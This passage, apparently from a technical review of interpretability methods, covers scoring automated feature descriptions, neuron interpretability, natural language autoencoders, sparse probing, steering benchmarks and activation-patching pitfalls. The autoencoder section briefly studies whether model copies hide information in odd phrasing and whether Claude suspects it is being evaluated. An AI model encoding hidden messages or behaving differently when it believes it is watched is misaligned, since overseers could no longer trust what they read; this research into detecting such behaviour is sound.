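If unstable features only divide a shared region differently, several features of the second SAE together might reproduce a feature of the first that no single one can. Li tested this by fitting a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features to each feature of the first. In the half-size DINOv2 setting, this raised the number of successes only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560. In every setting, the combination succeeded for at most 11 of the weakly matched pairs. At least in these vision models, features without a close counterpart in another SAE can seldom be rebuilt from that SAE's other features, even if the two dictionaries cover the same region of the layer.

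## Testing what a feature means, and whether cross-layer features are clearer

A feature that reappears after retraining is still just a numbered direction until someone describes what it means. Describing it as "Michael Jordan" is a separate claim. A dictionary can contain millions of features, so researchers have one language model write the descriptions and another grade them.

### Writing and scoring descriptions

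Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out a widely used version of this procedure. They run the network over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, a language model then reads 40 short passages, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description of the pattern. A second model, the scorer, gets the description and has to predict what the feature does on other passages. Researchers set this test in several ways:

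- Simulation: the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths.
- Detection: the scorer reads whole passages and decides for each one whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- Fuzzing: some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.
- Generation: a model writes new passages that fit the description, and the researchers run them through the network to see whether they activate the feature.

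The same description can do well on one test and badly on another. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The description is enough to tell a marked link from other marked text, but not to predict which part of a link activates the feature. Another description, of verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Nearly every English passage contains such a verb, so the description is little help in predicting which passages activate the feature. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings agreed best with the fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), then simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

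Several of these tests can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. In a blog post on the same methods, the research group EleutherAI points out that a simulator could mark the word "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation, even if the feature is active only in some of them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the describer will probably leave out the condition, and the incomplete description will get a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn descriptions into text-search patterns and compared the matches with the features' actual activity. About half of the descriptions were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

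Generation is better at exposing descriptions that are too broad. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares generation to a test of precision, because a broad description leads the model to write passages that don't activate the feature. Detection on known examples is closer to a test of recall, which penalises descriptions that are too narrow. *Circuit Insights* (2025) scores generation by comparing how strongly the feature activates on the new passages and on natural text. The score is 1 if the new passages activate it much more strongly and 0 if there is no difference.

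A high score can also come from how the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their descriptions. In tests of a GPT-2 SAE, passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and those that didn't had 3.6. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in inactive passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969. The language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, apparently wasn't relying on the marks, because its score fell by only 0.001 when Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have relied on them, because it accepted active passages with an unmarked middle token, which was typical of inactive passages, 24 percentage points less often than other active ones. A score is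 therefore hard to interpret on its own, though Chen did not show that any published ranking of dictionaries is wrong.

Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score. Another control is to give the scorer a description of a different feature. On passages cut at random positions from ordinary text, simulations by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an average correlation of 0.194 with the true strengths when given the right description, and 0.019 when given the wrong one. The descriptions therefore contained some information about the features, but not much.

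### Weak activations and near misses

One feature in the study by Paulo and colleagues shows how the choice of examples affects the description. Given the strongest examples, the describer described the feature as being about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Its description from examples of all strengths also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The first description scored 0.74 on detection and the second 0.93.

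Detection scores are usually the average of two rates:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of active passages accepted} + \text{share of inactive passages rejected}\right)$$

Paulo and colleagues use 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the range from weakest to strongest, and 100 random inactive passages. They don't break down the two scores, but these invented counts would produce them. With the narrow description, the scorer accepts the 40 strongest active passages, which are about buffers, but only 10 of the 60 weaker ones, many of which are about film buffs or Buffy. It rejects 98 of the inactive passages, so the score is ½(0.50 + 0.98) = 0.74. With the broad description, it accepts 90 active passages and rejects 96 inactive ones, which gives 0.93.

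If the test had used only the strongest tenth of the active passages, the narrow description would have scored ½(1.00 + 0.98) = 0.99, even though it misses half of the feature's activity. Suppose instead that the inactive passages had resembled the description, such as texts about firewalls, padded envelopes and polishing cloths. If the scorer wrongly accepted 60 of them with the narrow description and 70 with the broad one, both scores would drop sharply.

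| Test passages | Narrow description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest tenth, random inactive | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| All strengths, random inactive | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| All strengths, near misses | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Even the 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because half of the test passages activate the feature, while hardly any passages in ordinary text do. If one passage in 1,000 activates the feature, a million passages include 1,000 active ones, and the scorer accepts 900 of them. It also accepts 4% of the 999,000 inactive ones, or about 40,000. Only about 2% of the passages it accepts would activate the feature.

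Newer studies include harder negatives. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) adds ten passages per feature on which the feature's signal rises but stays below the activation threshold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages that activate a different feature with a similar direction. It also has two language models grade each other's descriptions rather than their own.

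Showing the describer examples of all strengths doesn't always help. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a description about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. Examples of all strengths led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 and 0.57. The weaker activations may have had little in common. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested this idea by leaving out descriptions. In one test, the scorer sees several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. This was easier when the feature was strongly active, so weak activations are harder to interpret even when no description is involved.

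### Checking every possible input

For most features, nobody can list all the inputs that should activate them, so tests rely on samples. Addition is an exception. Ameisen and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted which prompts activated each feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Within that set of prompts, the plot completely describes the feature.

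The plots showed many mistakes in the labels the researchers had given these features after reading ordinary text examples. One feature responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, but they had labeled it as meaning that a sum ends in 5. The answers that followed in the text ended in 5, so the examples fit both labels. The researchers also had trouble telling apart features that represent rough magnitudes at different scales. And they couldn't always tell whether a feature responded only to a few inputs or whether those inputs were just common in the dataset.

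The two labels in the first mistake cover very different numbers of prompts. A feature for sums ending in 5 would be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, including 7+8 and 21+14, while a feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 would be active on 100. A standard detection test would probably miss the difference, because all the active passages fit the wrong label and random passages rarely contain sums. A generation test would have a good chance of finding it, because if a model wrote sums ending in 5 with otherwise random digits, nine out of ten would fail to activate the feature.

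The wrong label also puts the feature at the wrong step of the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Whether it is active depends on a total, $g(a) + h(b)$, to which each number contributes separately, and

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

A "sum is 5" feature would need both totals on the left to be positive. At least one total on the right would then also be positive, so the feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and the feature for 6 and 9 is part of that step. An analyst who mistook this feature for one that represents the sum would leave the step out of the circuit.

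People made these mistakes too, but Ameisen and colleagues still generally found human labels more reliable than those from their automated pipeline. They expect labelling to be much harder for fuzzier subjects, such as the many shades of refusal. Wrong labels can also spoil later experiments that treat them as correct. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) mentions a feature that is active on phrases such as "rather than" but whose Neuronpedia label is about technical and computational terms. The researchers had trained a model to describe features and graded its answers against such labels. When they inspected 100 answers that had scored zero, they could attribute only about 28% to unexplained errors by their model.

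### Are features clearer when they span layers?

The simplest way to move from describing a layer to describing a computation is to replace SAEs with transcoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the outputs of the same MLPs. They also tested skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output so that the features only have to account for what the map doesn't capture. The results below are for dictionaries with 32 active features per token.

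| Model | Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 0.28 |
| Pythia 160M | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 0.46 |
| Pythia 160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.44 |

Descriptions of transcoder features also stayed accurate at lower activation strengths than descriptions of SAE features did, which suggests that transcoder features keep one meaning even when weakly active. The advantage appeared in all the models tested and is larger than the noise of 0.016 that Chanin measured for a similar score. However, the transcoders read the MLP's input and the SAEs read its output, so part of the advantage may come from where they read. In their 2024 study, Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream scored slightly better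 than SAEs on MLP outputs. The inactive passages were also not chosen to closely resemble the active ones. Both frozen SAEs and networks with random weights can do almost as well as properly trained ones on such scores.

For CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues used two scores that don't rely on a written description of the feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) explains both. In the sort test, a language model is given the strongest examples for two features and one new passage, and predicts which feature the passage activates. In the contrastive test, a model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis. The scorer is then given the strongest examples of a feature that is active on only one of the sentences, and must identify that sentence. Both tests measure whether a feature's strongest examples predict its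 behaviour elsewhere.

CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on both tests, and larger CLTs did better than smaller ones. Both kinds of transcoder did far better than the model's own neurons, even after the researchers set all weak neuron activations to zero. By these measures, features that span layers are somewhat clearer. But the sort test is easy when the two features are unrelated. Anthropic also cautioned that its tests cover only one notion of interpretability and probably can't detect small differences between dictionaries.

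A feature can be predictable and still not correspond to the concept an analyst has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve, but found only features that were each active on some of them. This is feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. Enlarging the CLT improved the scores but made the features less general, which worsened the splitting.

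Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's inputs. A feature for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a "lion" feature already covers it, and a feature for US cities may leave out New York and Los Angeles. Training encourages this because it penalises active features, and activating only the specific feature brings a smaller penalty than activating both. These gaps barely affect the score on a detection test, because the label "US cities" fits every passage that does activate the feature, and passages about New York are rare among random negatives. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, transcoders had about as much absorption as SAEs, though the measurements were noisy.

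Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by grouping features by hand. For example, they asked a model to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Each box in their circuit diagrams is therefore a set of CLT features that a person grouped for one prompt. The researchers did not score how coherent these groups are and left readers to judge.

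Another way to learn features across layers is a crosscoder, which takes the activations of several layers at once and reconstructs them all from one shared list of features. *fmxcoders* (2026) shows that only one or two layers determine whether the average crosscoder feature is active. The features look cross-layer because their decoder weights are spread evenly over the layers. Features that drew on more layers tended to represent concepts, such as US states and cities, while the more common one-layer features tended to respond to surface patterns, such as digits.

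The proposed remedy, the fmxcoder, restricts how much the weights can differ between layers and hides random layers during training, so that a feature can't depend on any single one. When a language model judged the features, fmxcoders had 3 to 13 times as many with a coherent meaning as standard crosscoders did. *fmxcoders* reports that ordinary per-layer SAEs also beat standard crosscoders on a test of how well features pick out known concepts. These results show that training a dictionary on several layers doesn't by itself make features clearer, and that evenly spread weights are poor evidence that a feature spans layers. They don't carry over directly to CLTs, whose features read from a single layer by design.

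### The case for native neurons

Every dictionary in these comparisons is a substitute for neurons, which most researchers consider too polysemantic to interpret. Several studies in 2026 disputed this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. That makes circuits of neurons practical to study but doesn't show that the neurons have clear meanings.

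The interpretability company Goodfire has made the stronger claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They concluded that a description mainly has to explain when a neuron is strongly active. AI agents then wrote descriptions by running experiments on each neuron, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

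- Given a description, a judge model could predict whether a passage would activate the neuron with 95% accuracy, measured against random text.
- After ablating a neuron, the researchers put back values that a model had predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.
- New passages written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

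The test behind the 95% figure has the same weakness as all tests against random text, and including near misses would probably lower the figure. The 73% figure is better evidence than an ordinary simulation score, which measures only how well predicted and real activity correlate. The 73% figure measures whether the predicted activity works in place of the neuron's real activity in the network, but it applies only to strong activations.

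Tigges and colleagues also trace which other neurons activate a neuron and which ones use its output, and they conclude that most neurons have one dominant role. As a control, they include random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. This control is needed because if random directions had equally few roles, the apparent simplicity would come from the method of counting roles rather than from anything special about neurons.

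Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the same company. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The audits count a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activity separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

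The 90% depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards this as an ordinary expansion to related text, not an arbitrary mixture. That is a reasonable argument against superposition as the cause. But someone who labelled the neuron "the letters iy" would still fail to predict its response to "do it yourself", and a description that covers all three amounts to a short list. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with such choices and with how many of the weaker activations one examines.

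These findings don't directly contradict the poor scores for neurons in the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues. The two sets of results come from different models, and Goodfire's descriptions come from experiments and can list several roles, while the earlier test relied on the examples that activated a neuron most strongly. If Goodfire's results hold up, neurons would have an important advantage, since using them requires no claim about how well they reconstruct the model's activations.

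### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE breaks an activation into features that each still need a label. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes the whole activation in text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA is a single-layer method because its input is the vector at one token in one layer.

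An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

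The verbalizer (AV) is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor (AR) reconstruct the activation more accurately. Both copies first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This typically brings the explained variance to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true or means what it appears to mean. The two copies could learn to encode information in word order or odd phrasing. In early experiments without the practice summaries, some NLAs began producing garbled text while their explained variance rose. To test for this kind of code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information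 must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer could also succeed by repeating the input. It sometimes quotes whole sentences, but its descriptions are under 500 tokens long, so it can't reproduce all of a longer context.

Each of these texts describes a single activation on a single input, so detection scores don't suit them. The researchers instead had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims about the input and check them. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference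 was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reveal information that the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Performance on five such tests improved with training, though sometimes only slightly. On one, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The descriptions mostly agreed with the SAE features active on the same text, but SAE features tend to be too general to confirm a specific claim.

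Claims about what the model is thinking are the most interesting and the hardest to check. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that even a claim about dogs in a baking recipe might be true of the computation. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. To test claims that Claude suspects it is being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, which should make suspicion less likely. Such claims became rarer or stayed at the same level in all eleven evaluations. They also appeared in only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. These results support treating an increase in such claims as a sign of increased suspicion, but not taking any single claim literally.

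They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token, ran the original and edited text through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't insert the word "odd", so the effect can't come from just promoting a word in the new description. In a similar experiment with a poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

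## Testing whether a single-layer feature affects behaviour

Editing a natural language autoencoder's description changes a whole activation. Researchers can also intervene on a single feature to test whether the model uses it.

### Sparse probing

A sparse probe is a classifier that takes only a few features as input. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues use such probes in *SAEBench* (2025), a widely adopted set of SAE tests. For a concept such as a profession, they average each feature's strength over the tokens of each text. They then find the feature whose average differs most between texts with and without the concept, train a classifier on that feature alone, and measure its accuracy on new texts. They also run the test with two and five features.

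A classifier's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the model uses it, because researchers add the classifier and the model never runs it. Suppose the later layers respond to an activation $x$ only through $r \cdot x$. A feature with direction $d$ can predict a concept perfectly, but if $r \cdot d = 0$, removing the feature doesn't change how the later layers respond.

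Sparse probes can still test whether an SAE isolates a concept well. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared them with ordinary linear probes, which use the whole activation. Both kinds of probe had to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained them on one collection of prompts and jailbreaks and tested them on another. They expected the sparse probes to transfer better because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

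The linear probe generalised better than the probes built on SAE features. It ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones more than 99.9% of the time, even in the new collection. Single features did much worse. Probes with about 20 features did well on prompts like the training ones but clearly worse on the new collection. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation also transferred less well, so the SAE had lost relevant information.

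The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. Correcting such flaws probably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat baselines under difficult conditions.

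After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do badly on this task.

### Ablating, clamping and steering

To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers change its strength and let the rest of the model run. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a common procedure. They compute the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}(f)$, change one feature's strength from $f_i$ to $\alpha$, decode the new list of strengths, and add $e$ back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

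$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero ablates the feature. Setting it to another fixed value is called clamping. Researchers can also add a fixed multiple of $d_i$ whatever the current strength is, which is the simplest form of steering. Suppose that a "Michael Jordan" feature has a strength of 7 at "Jordan" and 0 at "plays". The interventions then move the two activations along $d_i$ by these amounts:

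| Intervention | At "Jordan" | At "plays" |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | −7 | 0 |
| Clamp to 20 | +13 | +20 |
| Add 20 | +20 | +20 |

Without the error term, the edit would also replace the activation with its imperfect reconstruction, and a researcher could mistake the resulting damage for an effect of the feature.

Ablation tests whether the feature matters at the strength it has on a real input. Clamping and steering test what the feature can do at a strength the researcher chooses, which may be far above its natural range. A large effect at that strength doesn't show that the model normally relies on the feature. Jørgensen and Hansen tried strengths from 100 to 575 and picked the best one for each feature, then scored it on a separate set of replies. Scoring it on the same replies would inflate the result if that strength had done well by chance.

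The effect of an edit also depends on the layer and token where it is made. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature at every token, which suits a topic that should run through a whole reply. For a fact about one entity, the edit needs to be made at that entity's token, before attention heads have moved the information to other tokens. Karvonen and colleagues note that ablating features at the original token has no effect in later layers, once the information has reached the final position. On the Jordan prompt, ablating a feature at "Jordan" in a late layer could therefore show no effect even if the feature was essential in an earlier layer.

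Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that features in early layers mostly reflect the input, while features in late layers more often promote particular output tokens. A layer 8 feature in Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary". Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a layer 22 feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, although the inputs that activated the feature most strongly weren't words for hair. A label based on what activates a feature can therefore be a poor guide to how the feature affects the output.

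An output score measures a feature's direct effect on the model's output. To compute it, researchers first find the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would promote most if it were passed straight to the output. They then add a large amount of the feature while the model processes a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and record how probable and how highly ranked the best of these tokens becomes. Features in the middle layers usually score low, but they could still affect behaviour through later features. For example, a "Michael Jordan" feature might activate a later "basketball" feature without promoting any token itself.

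Every intervention can also have side effects. In one SAEBench test, researchers try to remove dangerous biology knowledge by clamping selected features to negative values whenever they are active. They measure the loss of accuracy on biology questions and check that accuracy on unrelated subjects stays the same, because an edit that damaged the whole model would also lower the biology score.

### Changing one fact about an entity

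Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, build the check for side effects into the score. To change a city's country without changing its other attributes, they copy feature strengths from a run on another city, so that each copied strength is one the model actually produces. For an SAE, the test works like this:

1. The model processes "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher records the strengths of the features chosen to represent "country" at the last token of "Tokyo".
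2. The model processes "Paris is in the country of". In the same layer, at the last token of "Paris", the researcher sets those features to their Tokyo strengths and leaves the others alone.
3. The edit has worked if the answer changes from France to Japan.
4. The researcher repeats the edit on prompts about other attributes. After "People in Paris speak", for example, the answer should still be French.

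The cause score is the share of country prompts on which the answer changes to the other city's country. The isolation score is the share of answers that stay the same, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the average of these two scores.

Suppose that the edit changes the country correctly on 70 of 100 prompts. The language stays the same on 60% of prompts, the continent on 80%, the time zone on 85%, and the latitude and longitude on 90% each. Isolation is then the average of these five figures, 0.81, and the final score is 0.755. Two trivial edits are useful for comparison, with invented figures for the first:

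| Edit | Cause | Isolation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Change the country features | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.755 |

On Llama 2 7B, the SAEs scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new prompt wordings, slightly lower than an edit that changes nothing would score. The best method, which learned its directions from examples of the desired changes, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. But Huang and colleagues chose the SAE features with a classifier that predicted the attribute, which selects features for the information they carry rather than for their effects.

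SAEBench instead chooses features by training directly on cause and isolation. In Chanin's audit of SAEBench, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.706 with this method. A supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues use as a reference reached 0.87. This way of choosing features may account for much of the improvement over the earlier SAE scores, though the model and the SAEs changed too. A good score doesn't prove that the dictionary is good, since SAEs with mostly frozen directions did about as well as trained ones on this test.

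A low isolation score also doesn't always mean that the features are bad. Every supervised method that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating a city's country from its language. The model may store the two together, or it may infer one from the other. If it infers language from country, changing Paris's country to Japan would also change its language, because the model uses the edited fact consistently.

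### SAEBench's results

RAVEL is one of eight measures in SAEBench. The others cover reconstruction, automated descriptions, sparse probing, feature absorption, knowledge removal, and two forms of concept removal. Karvonen and colleagues applied the benchmark to more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features.

In one comparison of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs were worse at reconstruction than several other types but best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and feature descriptions, but for most SAE types they worsened feature absorption and made it harder to remove a concept by ablating a fixed number of features.

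In the two concept-removal measures, researchers ablate features and then measure the effect on a classifier they trained themselves. They don't run the rest of the language model, so these measures don't test its behaviour. Chanin found further faults in both measures. The scores with 500 ablated features fell as SAEs trained for longer, and he recommends against using either measure. The case for Matryoshka SAEs therefore rests mainly on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL.

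### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether features can control long pieces of text. They took 500 concepts for each layer they tested from the labels of Gemma Scope features. The model had to follow ordinary instructions while the researchers steered it towards a concept. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give

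$$\frac{3}{1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1} = 1.5$$

and a zero on any of the three gives zero overall. Stronger steering made every method follow instructions less well. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B, including later ones from Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
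| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result to steer the model. Difference in means is much simpler than training an SAE, yet it beat the SAEs in the original comparison.

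AxBench also shows that how well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers the model. Averaged over four combinations of model and layer, a linear probe scored 0.940 on detection, where guessing would give 0.5, but only 0.098 on steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature for each concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, while steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

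Arad and colleagues attribute the poor steering results partly to the choice of features, and discarding features with low output scores did improve them. But their SAE scores were already higher than the original ones before any features were discarded. At layer 31, this initial difference accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement, so differences in the steering procedure must also matter. Discarding features also removes their concepts from the average, while the scores for the other methods are averaged over all 500 concepts.

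Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to labels, using the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Leaving the output score out of the selection made little difference, so a good match with a label was often enough to find a feature with the expected effect. However, 50 selected matches are an easier test than AxBench's random sample of concepts.

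*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that picking the features most strongly associated with a behaviour isn't the best way to steer it. Features similar in direction to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, as one would expect if the dictionary had split one concept among several features.

The later results weaken AxBench's conclusion about SAEs but not its finding that prompting works better. That finding is a strong reason to use prompts to control a model, but it is weaker evidence about whether a feature is real, since a prompt can act through many parts of the model at once. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage and consider it more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

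### When later layers compensate

An ablation can have a small effect even if the ablated part was important, because other parts may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer from a 7-billion-parameter model during factual recall, another attention layer increased its contribution. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and had been suggested as a cause.

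In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models of several families and sizes compensate similarly for the loss of a single attention head when processing ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, though it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

Suppose the logit for "basketball" is 5, and one head directly contributes 2 of that. When a researcher ablates the head, the other components' total contribution rises from 3 to 4.2, so the logit falls by only 0.8. Judged by that fall, the head appears less than half as important as it was in the intact model. The researcher can detect this compensation by comparing the fall in the logit with the head's direct contribution.

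Rushing and Nanda identify two reasons that removing a component can have less effect than expected. The model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Some neurons also normally cancel part of what an attention head writes, and they cancel less when the head is removed. These experiments removed heads and layers, not SAE features. But the rescaling applies to anything in the residual stream, so a weak effect from ablating a feature isn't good evidence that the model doesn't use it.

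### When a patch creates the effect it measures

The opposite error is to find an effect that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Activation patching can replace an activation's component along a single direction $v$, leaving the rest alone. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations on two prompts, patching from A into B gives

$$a_B' = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Take a layer with two dimensions. The first differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second can change the output, but it is zero on both prompts. Let the activations be $a_A = (4, 0)$ and $a_B = (-4, 0)$, and let $v$ be the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patch produces

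$$a_B' = (-4, 0) + (4, 4) = (0, 4)$$

The second dimension is now 4, a value it has on neither prompt, and the output changes. The patch has used the difference in a disconnected dimension to activate a dormant one, which makes it look as if the model represents the difference between the prompts along $v$. Patching the whole activation exposes the problem, because it turns $(-4, 0)$ into $(4, 0)$, which leaves the second dimension at zero and has no effect on the output.

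MLP layers are especially prone to this problem. If a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space can't affect its output. In a task where a model has to work out which of two people receives something, Makelov and colleagues found such a misleading direction in an MLP layer that contributes little to the answer. They found others in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't appear to store it.

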